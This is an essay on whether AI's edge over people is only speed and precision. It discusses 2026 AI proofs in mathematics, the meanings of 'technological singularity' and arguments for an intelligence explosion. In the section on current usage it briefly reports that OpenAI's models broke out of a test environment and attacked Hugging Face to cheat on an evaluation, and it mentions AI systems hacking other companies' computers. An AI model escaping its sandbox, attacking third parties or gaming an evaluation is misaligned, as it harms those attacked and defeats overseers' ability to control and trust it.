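Nobody finds proofs like this, and Deutsch doesn't suggest that they do. On his account, people guess at an explanation, look for faults in it and try to improve it, and they can also improve the way they guess. If so, a slow thinker might in time discover whatever methods a cleverer mind uses. Deutsch may be right, but this doesn't follow from the fact that people can carry out any program, and the discovery could take an enormous amount of time.

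According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom says that different kinds of superintelligence differ in *direct reach*, because each is especially good at different tasks, but have the same *indirect reach*, because each could eventually create the others. People could likewise reach a theorem indirectly by building a machine that proves it.

Deutsch's view is most plausible as a claim about indirect reach. The speed-and-precision claim is about direct reach, since it is meant to explain why a machine does something better than people do. If the machine does better because it uses a better method, speed and precision alone don't explain its success, even if people would have invented the same method in ten thousand years.

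### An average student, a million times faster

Suppose a student of average ability suddenly thinks a million times faster, never forgets anything, never gets bored, and has a good library. In one day she does about 2,700 years' worth of thinking.

She could learn any method in the library and apply it almost instantly. She would match a machine at anything it does well only because it follows a known procedure quickly and remembers many facts. It is much harder to say whether she would prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century.

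One reason to think she might is that people with brains much like hers created all of mathematics in about the time she has in a day. She would also learn as she worked, so she wouldn't just think the same thoughts faster. Rapid practice improved AlphaGo Zero's judgement as well as its speed.

On the other hand, more practice doesn't always help. Many people play chess for forty years and hardly improve after the first five. Mathematics is also the work of many people, some of whom had ideas that others with the same books and time didn't.

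One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* thinks history shows that more thinking doesn't produce proportionally more great work. There may be a thousand times as many trained composers today as in the eighteenth century, but there aren't a thousand Mozarts. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, offered a different explanation. The early graphene experiments were simple, and one of them won a Nobel prize, but later ones were far harder because somebody had already done the easy ones. Both explanations fit the facts, so we can't judge from the number of Mozarts how far the student would get.

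### Learning from little, and learning on the job

People who think machines lack something that speed can't supply often point to learning. A child who has seen one picture of a zebra can recognise another zebra, whereas a neural network with no earlier training may need thousands of pictures.

But current models bring prior learning to a new task. When GPT-6 Astra could keep its reasoning, it usually needed fewer moves than the median human player to learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. So models can now learn some new things from very few examples, but their initial training still takes far more data than a person's education does. A faster computer can process that data sooner, but it can't supply missing data. If only twelve people have ever had a disease, a doctor who can learn from twelve cases has an advantage over a program that needs twelve thousand, however fast the program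 runs.

Continuing to learn on the job is a clearer weakness. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. During a task it can use whatever is in its current text, but afterwards it has only the notes that it or its software has kept. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, and Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep only its notes.

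Better notes would help a great deal, and a computer can store them exactly. But notes preserve some kinds of knowledge better than others. An editor who has worked with a writer for ten years could write down the writer's preferences, and a new editor who read them would still miss things. A system that read its notes faster would still lack whatever they left out. Developers might solve this by changing the method, so that a model's parameters change as it works.

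### Lovelace's objection

The oldest belief about what machines lack is that they can't come up with new ideas. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Babbage's Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. If this were true of all computers, they could only carry out human methods, and their only advantages would be speed and precision.

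Turing replied that Lovelace was describing the machine she knew about, and that her evidence gave her little reason to expect one that could learn. Some complained that a machine never does anything really new, but he doubted whether people could be sure that they did either. Someone's original work might have grown from what a teacher taught them, or come from following well-known principles.

Turing also said that machines often surprised him. This is a weak reply by itself, since a roulette wheel surprises people too, but he also explained how an orderly machine can be surprising. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, wrongly, that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. Because people don't, working out the consequences has merit and can produce surprises.

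This last point matters most for mathematics, because every theorem follows from the axioms. If deriving consequences from accepted premises didn't count as originating anything, no mathematician would have originated a theorem. Lovelace's objection therefore needs a standard that human mathematicians meet and machines don't. The most likely candidate is producing a new concept or a new way of connecting old ones. Two results from late 2026 are good places to look for this.

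### What Alpöge and Claude each did

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A number near *x* has roughly a 1 in ln *x* chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are below any limit. In the version that Aaronson considers easiest to understand (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), the hypothesis is that the error in this estimate never gets much bigger than the square root of the limit. For example, the estimate for primes below a trillion is about 37.6 billion, which is too high by about 38,000, well under the square root of a trillion, which is a million.

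Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about a simpler system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. In that system, polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeated roots each time they occur, and differentiation can reveal the repeats. If every solution of an equation is a tenfold root of such a polynomial, the equation has at most ten solutions. This method doesn't work for whole numbers because they can't be differentiated in the ordinary way.

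Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with the substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge's own statement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is less definite about who thought of the chain. He says he had the plan to combine two very different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and guided the work to the right setting for them. The ideas then "led us" to the chain. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand links. Alpöge says Claude made tens of contributions as striking as this one.

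He had also prepared for years. Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes him as saying that he had secretly planned since his student days to attempt the problem, and had tried to learn every tool that might be useful. The final stretch took less than six weeks by his timeline, which starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone. The mathematician Steven Strogatz likewise compares Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The comparison fits the choice of direction better than the later work. A jockey can see where the horse has gone, but Alpöge admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts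 Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

### Does the proof contain new ideas?

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. That is a useful standard, but nobody can apply it with confidence yet. According to the article, the proof it covers is too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

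Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the chess computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. To see how widely Claude had searched, he sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields, both the highest of the five.

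This supports the idea that Claude found connections across mathematics that a specialist might have missed. But Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, produced the map automatically from the names of files and results. A proof of 17 million lines is also more likely to touch many fields than a short one. And a proof can use many fields without finding a new connection between them, since mathematicians already knew some of the links. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile is more definite, saying in *Levent Alpöge ne yaptı?* (2026) that the proof would complete connections between branches of mathematics that had been only partial. He calls it something like a Rosetta Stone.

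The comparison with Deep Blue also understates what Claude had to do. Trying every possible argument is hopeless even for a proof of a thousand symbols, and this one is vastly longer, though Alpöge expects that it can be made much simpler. To find it, Claude must have been very good at guessing which arguments were worth trying. People supplied most of Deep Blue's method for judging positions, whereas Claude acquired its judgement in training, largely from what people had written.

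The speed-and-precision claim might still be true here if a sped-up person could have developed equally good judgement from the same books. Our student could certainly read the books in all 35 fields. Brian Conrey, an expert on the Riemann Hypothesis, doubts that any human was close to finding this proof, though he expects that there are simpler ones, according to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026).

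There may soon be a human proof to compare it with. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised his doctorate, calls it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it isn't fit to submit. If he completes it, he will have shown that an unaided person could prove the theorem, as Deutsch would expect. But Conrad says Masullo's approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's, so their proof would not simply be a faster version of his.

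Deutsch's view also implies that people can eventually understand Claude's proof, though they don't at present. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years reconstructing the ideas, since they work only at "biological speeds". If they succeed, that will be evidence that the proof isn't beyond human minds in the way that astronomy is beyond a dog's, but it won't show that they would have found the proof on their own.

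In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a long-standing partial result about the Riemann hypothesis. According to TechSpot, James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said the problem had needed a real new idea and that Claude's result seemed to provide one. His judgment is better evidence against Lovelace's objection than the length or fame of the later proof, because he was assessing the mathematics itself.

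### The invariant subspace problem

The second result is short enough for a specialist to read. When a globe turns, every point moves except those on the line through the poles. Points on the flat disc through the equator move but stay on the disc. Mathematicians call the line and the plane containing the disc *invariant subspaces* of the rotation, because the rotation never moves a point out of them.

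The invariant subspace problem is whether something similar is always true in a *Hilbert space*, which extends ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. Suppose a rule moves the points of such a space around, respects addition and scaling, and doesn't stretch distances without limit. Must it have an invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space? (The subspace must also be *closed*, meaning that it contains every point its own points approach.) In the 1970s and 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found rules with no such subspace in a broader class of spaces, which have lengths but may not have angles, but the question stayed open for Hilbert spaces.

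On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that proves the answer is no. Chip's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) describes the construction. It starts with rules on finite-dimensional spaces that send every point to zero when applied enough times. A simple example moves each number in a list one place to the right and drops the last. Applied repeatedly to (5, 7, 2), it gives (0, 5, 7), then (0, 0, 5), then (0, 0, 0). Claude used very small disturbances to join rules of this general kind on larger and larger spaces, then took the limit. The paper then proves by contradiction that the resulting rule has no invariant subspace.

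People did less of the mathematics here than in the Riemann proof. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) notes that Anthropic credits the work to an internal Claude model, and that the company's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself also ran the computer-readable version through three proof checkers and confirmed that it answers the original question about Hilbert spaces. Marcus's point that the Riemann proof needed extensive human guidance is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to this result.

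Claude did have a head start. According to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), the idea came from a manuscript OpenAI had posted on 27 September about a weaker problem. Claude read it on 5 November and had a proof by 14 November. It therefore learned from a new document and built on it, although it may not have kept what it learned for its next task.

The result doesn't seem to introduce a new kind of mathematics, since limits of finite constructions and small disturbances are familiar tools. But nobody had successfully combined them in this way, though they had been available for decades. If a new combination of known tools counts as an original idea when a person finds it, it should count when a machine does. Other mathematicians could have read the OpenAI manuscript in September, and Claude found a solution before any of them published one. That shows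 Claude was faster, but not whether they would have found the same construction with more time.

### Choosing the problem

A computer can prove millions of new theorems a second if it doesn't matter which ones. For example, it could add numbers that nobody has added before. All of these theorems would be true, but hardly any would be worth knowing. A mathematician has to decide what is worth proving, and neither speed nor precision provides a standard for this.

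In most of the recent cases, people chose the problem. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting the problem, according to Fortune (2026). Mathew was satisfied that anyone could check the answer, but wanted "to be able to tell a story" about why it was right. Such a story often helps mathematicians choose their next problem by suggesting where else the same reason might apply.

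The August result is a partial exception. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that a staff member asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but made progress on a related question during the attempt. TechSpot reports that the people involved mostly encouraged it to keep going. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Axios (*AI is changing math*, 2026) that this showed AI could do interesting research and not only solve the specific problems people give it.

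Sutherland's judgement seems fair, since deciding which part of a hard problem to attack is a large part of research. But mathematicians had cared about the related question for decades. A system can learn from their writing what they find important, and so choose sensibly among existing problems. It would be more impressive if a system posed a question that mathematicians had ignored but later agreed was important. The two most famous results don't test this ability, because Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859 and the invariant subspace problem was decades old when Claude solved it.

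## What writers mean by "technological singularity"

In July 2026, Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, his evidence included AI systems that had solved open problems in mathematics and others that had hacked into outside companies' computers. Sam Altman said much the same a few days later, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, followed in October. Their claims were not all the same, because writers use *technological singularity* for several ideas about runaway or unpredictable technological change.

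### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having an ordinary value. Suppose a quantity equals 100 ÷ (2050 − year). It is 2 in 2000, 10 in 2040 and 100 in 2049, but it has no value in 2050 because division by zero is undefined. A quantity that doubles every year also grows fast, but it has an ordinary value in every year.

Physicists use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where Einstein's theory of gravity gives an infinite density and stops being useful. Around the centre is the *event horizon*, a boundary that not even light can cross from the inside, so people outside can't see what happens inside. Writers on technology often have this boundary in mind when they say "singularity".

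Sandberg explains in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that the mathematical meaning of "singularity" leads many readers to assume that a technological singularity must involve something infinite, and so to dismiss it as physically impossible. Hardly anyone defends the infinite version. A formula that fits past growth but gives infinity in some future year is a sign that growth will have to change its pattern before then.

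### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" for human history comes from a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam recalled in *John von Neumann*, his 1958 obituary of the mathematician. The two had talked about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's sentence doesn't mention thinking machines, and Vinge later pointed out that von Neumann seems to have meant normal progress.

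The machines come from I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. His argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper of 1965 that some writers date to 1966, goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
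3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an *intelligence explosion*, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He never used the word "singularity", according to Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*.

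His definition requires more than the matching claim does, since a machine that only equalled people wouldn't far surpass them. It also requires more than his argument needs, because a machine much better than people at designing machines could start the process even if it was very bad at writing poetry.

In 1993 Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attached the word to superhuman intelligence, which he called "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, people would only get more technical riches than they could absorb. He described four ways it might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. People might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Only the first requires a machine that could match people on its own.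 Vinge suspected that improving people would be much easier than building AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans.

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, because computer hardware had been improving steadily for decades. AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so he was more specific and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. That range ends in four years. He also thought that if Penrose or Searle was right about the limits of computers, there might be a golden age but no singularity, with hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the design work.

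Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is about the acceleration of technology as a whole. Sandberg describes Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". Each stage of technology supplies better methods for creating the next, so progress is exponential. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of growth also increases. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, and another replaces it.

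Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and the singularity to follow around 2045, when people would merge with machines. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Kahn (2026) explains in *Welcome to the singularity* that the merger would use nanotechnology and direct connections between brains and computers.

### Nine meanings in three groups

Sandberg lists nine meanings of the term and notes that Vinge's essay alone uses several of them. He identifies three main groups, which are also the three "schools" in an essay by Yudkowsky (2007), a researcher who writes about the risks of AI. Sandberg doesn't sort all nine meanings into the groups, so some placements in this table are a matter of judgement.

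| Group | Meaning | What happens | Writers Sandberg mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, Smart |
| | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more technology | Flake |
| | Complexity disaster | A more connected world brings larger gains but less stability, until there is a crisis | Sornette, West |
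| | Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down | Modis |
| | Infinite progress | Some kind of progress becomes infinitely fast | Almost nobody |
| Horizon of prediction | Prediction horizon | People can no longer predict the future | Vinge |
| | Phase transition | A new form of organisation appears, for example when other intelligences succeed humanity | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
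| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| | Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates an intelligence greater than ours | The Singularity Institute |

Two people who use the word can therefore expect opposite things, since one meaning is the inflexion point where progress starts to slow down and another is the point where progress becomes infinitely fast. Yudkowsky objects that the inflexion point is only a definition and comes with no reason to think that this moment in history would matter more than others.

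### Which meanings need more than faster machines

Yudkowsky summarizes the central claim of accelerating change as the idea that technological change feeds on itself, so it is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. Most of that acceleration happened before computers existed. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint and iron. Faster machines add to the acceleration as other good tools do, but it doesn't require machines that match or surpass human minds.

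A very large acceleration in economic growth might require faster minds. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double. Doubling took 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer societies, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another change of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. Bostrom doesn't put much weight on this pattern, and two earlier jumps are a small sample. But he says it is hard to imagine such growth without minds that are much faster and more efficient than biological ones. Those minds would not necessarily have to be of a higher quality.

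A horizon of prediction requires minds that people can't keep up with. Machines that only matched people wouldn't create one just by being intelligent, since people already predict each other fairly well. Greater speed could be enough. If machines did a century's research in a year, forecasting next year would be about as hard as forecasting the next century is now. People might still understand each discovery once somebody explained it. If the machines also had the strong superhumanity that Vinge described, with minds that differ from ours in more than speed, people might never understand what had happened.

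Yudkowsky gives the argument for an absolute horizon. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, so nobody can predict a future that depends on minds smarter than ours. This conclusion is too strong, because an ordinary player who can't guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. Similarly, someone who knew a superintelligent machine's goal might predict the result without knowing how the machine would achieve it.

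An intelligence explosion requires machines that are at least as good as people at designing AI, but they don't have to match people at anything else. Greater speed could start one. A machine with a good engineer's skills and a hundred times her speed would do a century of her thinking in a year, and might use it to design a faster successor. But it would probably also look for better methods, as human engineers do, and these can make a very large difference. AlphaGo Zero had a much higher rating than AlphaGo Lee while using a twelfth as many chips. An explosion that began with speed alone would therefore probably come to involve better methods too.

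Speed would help less if improving AI involved a lot of waiting. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three cases. In the first, better software is enough to keep AI improving faster and faster. In the second, AI also has to improve chip technology, and in the third, chip production as well. Training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory, so faster thinking would speed up the first kind of explosion far more than the third.

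### How Kurzweil's dates conflict with Vinge's horizon

Yudkowsky observes that the three schools' central claims support each other, but their strongest ones tend to contradict each other. The strongest claim about accelerating change is that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when it will reach a given level.

Exponential curves make dates look easy to predict, because even a large error in the level required changes the date only moderately. Vinge reports that at a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the power of a human brain, while others suspected they might be ten billion times too weak. If computers doubled in power every year, they would close the smaller gap in about 10 years and the larger one in about 33. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten million, but the dates are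 only 23 years apart.

Kurzweil's forecast also requires the curve to keep its shape, and the other two schools give reasons to expect that it won't. He expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, sixteen years later. If minds greater than ours make the future unpredictable, nobody can know what will happen that long after they arrive. If machines start an intelligence explosion soon after 2029, progress should become much faster than the old curve predicts, and 2045 may be far too late.

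Kurzweil could reply that his law already allows the growth rate to increase. But to get a date from it, he would have to know how quickly machines will improve once they do most of the improving themselves. People did nearly all the work behind the progress he can measure.

Vinge's dates don't have this problem. He was predicting when people would reach the horizon, which is possible without seeing past it.

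### How people use the word now

Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, borrows from all three schools. It opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", yet also describes progress as "one smooth curve" on which the singularity "happens bit by bit". Altman can't mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails, because he makes many predictions about what comes after it. For example, he expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

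He may mean a point of no return, which an event horizon also is. Bostrom made a similar comparison in 2026, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Someone who falls into a black hole can cross the event horizon without noticing, but they can never go back. If the singularity is like that, it could have begun even though life seems normal. People who say it has begun would then need evidence other than how life seems.

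In the essay, Altman is more careful about an intelligence explosion. He says that AI tools already help researchers build better AI, and calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, each AI system builds a better one. He adds that what is happening now isn't the same as an AI updating its own code without human involvement.

He was less careful in July 2026, when he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group said the attack didn't count as a singularity because the AI hadn't set its own goals and couldn't sustain itself. Good's definition doesn't include either condition.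 Under his definition, a machine could start an intelligence explosion because people had asked it to design a better machine.

Other leaders use the word differently. According to Shivam in *AI singularity explained*, Demis Hassabis said in May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. He thought the singularity itself was still to come.

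Clark, by contrast, said in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings that "The singularity is here". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* reports that he was talking about faster scientific discovery. Better AI would help researchers make discoveries, which would lead to better technology and then better AI. He also discussed an extreme scenario in which the US economy grows from $30.8 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is roughly 9% a year, a rate that doubles an economy in about eight years. This would be extraordinary for a rich country, but far slower than the doubling every two weeks in Bostrom's example.

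Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though they admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". To support the claim, the company told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year and that the number of companies incorporated through one of its products had more than doubled. These figures are some evidence of accelerating change in business, but they have little to do with whether machines are improving themselves or whether the future has become unpredictable.

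### What critics say

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that none of these leaders has defined the word, so he tries several definitions himself. He says technology hasn't escaped human control, because people could still turn AI off. He also says that people haven't merged with computers to become much smarter, as Kurzweil expects, and that no machine has passed Good's test. Marcus wrote this in July, before AI's most famous results in mathematics, but he is still right about Good's test, because it requires a machine to far surpass everyone at every intellectual activity.

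Shivam quotes a shorter objection from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." That is true if "singularity" means an intelligence explosion or a horizon of prediction. If it means accelerating change, rapid progress is at least a large part of it. Yampolskiy and Clark may therefore disagree more about the word's definition than about what is actually happening.

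A more substantial dispute is whether AI has begun to improve itself. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter say in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that it can't yet learn as it runs or make itself smarter. Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement but agrees that the lack of continual learning is a serious limitation. He compares current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom every day is the first day on the job. According to Shivam, the AI researcher Stuart Russell doubts that even Altman thinks AI has reached the threshold. Altman had said the month before that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

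Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, warns against relying on the feeling that now is the critical moment. If something doubles every year, it grows about as much in the latest year as in all earlier years combined. So from any point on an exponential curve, the past looks flat and the future looks steep. Altman makes the same observation in his essay to reassure readers that the singularity will feel manageable. Seth's conclusion is safer, because people would have the same feeling at every point on the curve, so the feeling isn't evidence that they have reached a special one.

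### Why some writers avoid the word

Bostrom avoided the term "singularity" in *Superintelligence* because people had used it in so many senses and it had acquired what he called "techno-utopian connotations". He wrote about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence instead. Forethought's researchers also write about an "intelligence explosion", and specify which kind they mean.

Yudkowsky complains that people mix the three schools together into "Singularity paste". He also describes readers who learn about the singularity thirdhand and conclude that it is a religion for computer enthusiasts. Crowcroft suspects that the confusion is sometimes deliberate. He accuses people who promote AI of mixing up the singularity with AGI and with the idea of becoming immortal by copying a mind into a computer.

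More exact terms make it easier to find out who is right. Researchers can investigate, for example, whether AI systems are designing better AI systems without human help. But it is hard to say what would show that the world is not in a singularity if daily life can go on as normal and each new product can count as a further sign.

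## Whether human-level machines would lead to a singularity

Of the things people mean by "singularity", an intelligence explosion has the clearest argument behind it. Chalmers restates Good's version in a form that shows what it assumes:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person will follow soon after.
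3. If that happens, AI far more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI far more intelligent than any person before too long.

"Far more intelligent" means at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. "Before long" again means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition that nothing prevents what it describes.

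### From human level upwards

Chalmers supports the prediction of human-level AI with his arguments from brain emulation and evolution.

Whether human-level AI would lead to more intelligent AI depends on how people build it. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Similarly, copying a brain more exactly wouldn't make the copy cleverer than the original. Machine learning has more room for improvement, because developers can change the learning procedure or run it for longer. The best current systems come from machine learning and have improved every year, so the step beyond human-level AI is fairly easy to accept. However, systems that learn from human work might level off near human ability. Companies partly avoid this by letting models learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers, but that works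 better for mathematics than for biology, where feedback is slow and expensive.

The step to AI far above human level is the most doubtful. It depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, 49 generations multiply intelligence by more than 100. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

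To support the thesis, Chalmers compares Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the difference in design ability was small. Both replies are good, and even without them, one example couldn't show that gains would stay proportionate for dozens of generations.

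Speed alone can't establish either of the steps above human level, because Chalmers doesn't count a mind as more intelligent just because it runs faster. Speed can support the claim that each step would come "soon after" the one before, since faster machines would finish each round of design in less time.

### Infinite speed in four years

A separate argument predicts an explosion of speed. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1985, and Hutter quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. Suppose AI researchers take over the work, and each doubling takes two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next one takes a year, and the one after that six months:

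2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The tenth doubling would take about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. After four years, speed would be infinite.

This assumes that every doubling is equally hard and requires nothing but thought. The total time would still be finite if the doublings got somewhat harder. If each took one and a half times as much thought as the last, they would take 2, 1.5, 1.125 and so on calendar years, which add up to eight years. If each took twice as much thought as the last, every doubling would take two calendar years, and the AI researchers would only keep progress at its old pace.

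The assumption that doublings need only thought matters more. If making and testing each new chip took six months however fast the designers were, the doublings would settle at about one every six months. Speed would then grow a thousandfold every five years, which is extremely fast, but it would never become infinite.

### A growth equation

Sandberg discusses an equation that covers this kind of feedback more generally:

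rate of progress = *g* × *X*<sup>φ</sup>

Here *X* is the amount of knowledge, *g* sets the initial pace, and φ (phi) describes how strongly existing knowledge helps people or machines produce more. Dividing by *X* gives the percentage rate of growth, *g* × *X*<sup>φ − 1</sup>.

- If φ is below 1, the percentage rate falls as knowledge grows, so each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If φ is exactly 1, the percentage rate stays the same, which is ordinary exponential growth.
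- If φ is above 1, the percentage rate rises, each doubling is quicker than the last, and *X* becomes infinite on a definite date.

The speed-doubling argument corresponds to φ = 2, because a machine that is twice as fast doubles its speed in half the time.

Suppose φ = 2, *X* starts at 1 and *g* is 0.05 a year, so knowledge grows by 5% a year at first. When φ = 2, 1 ÷ *X* falls by *g* each year, so it goes from 1 to zero in 20 years, at which point *X* becomes infinite. The table compares this with two smaller values of φ.

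| Years | φ = ½ | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The three curves are still fairly close after ten years, so it would be hard to tell from rough measurements of the first decade whether an explosion was coming.

Since infinite knowledge in a finite time is impossible, some economists accept only equations that rule it out. Sandberg thinks this is a mistake, because an equation can describe growth accurately for a while and then stop applying. If some physical limit stopped *X* at 20, knowledge would never become infinite, but it would still have grown fivefold in the four years before it reached the limit, after taking 15 years to grow fourfold.

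Growth can also slow long before the predicted date. Thorstad mentions a model from 1960 in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population grew very fast for much of the twentieth century, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Ideas get harder to find

The most serious objection to an intelligence explosion is that research gets harder as it goes on. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would have the same trouble, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from who is working on it.

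His example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so the industry had to spend far more to keep up that pace.

This rise in effort doesn't by itself defeat the speed-doubling argument. There were about 21 doublings in that period, so each took only about 15% more effort than the one before. If thought were the only effort involved, and each doubling of speed doubled the amount of thinking done in a year, the series would add up to 4.7 years instead of four. The more serious problem is that these figures measure effort in money spent, and some of that money bought equipment, which faster thinking doesn't supply.

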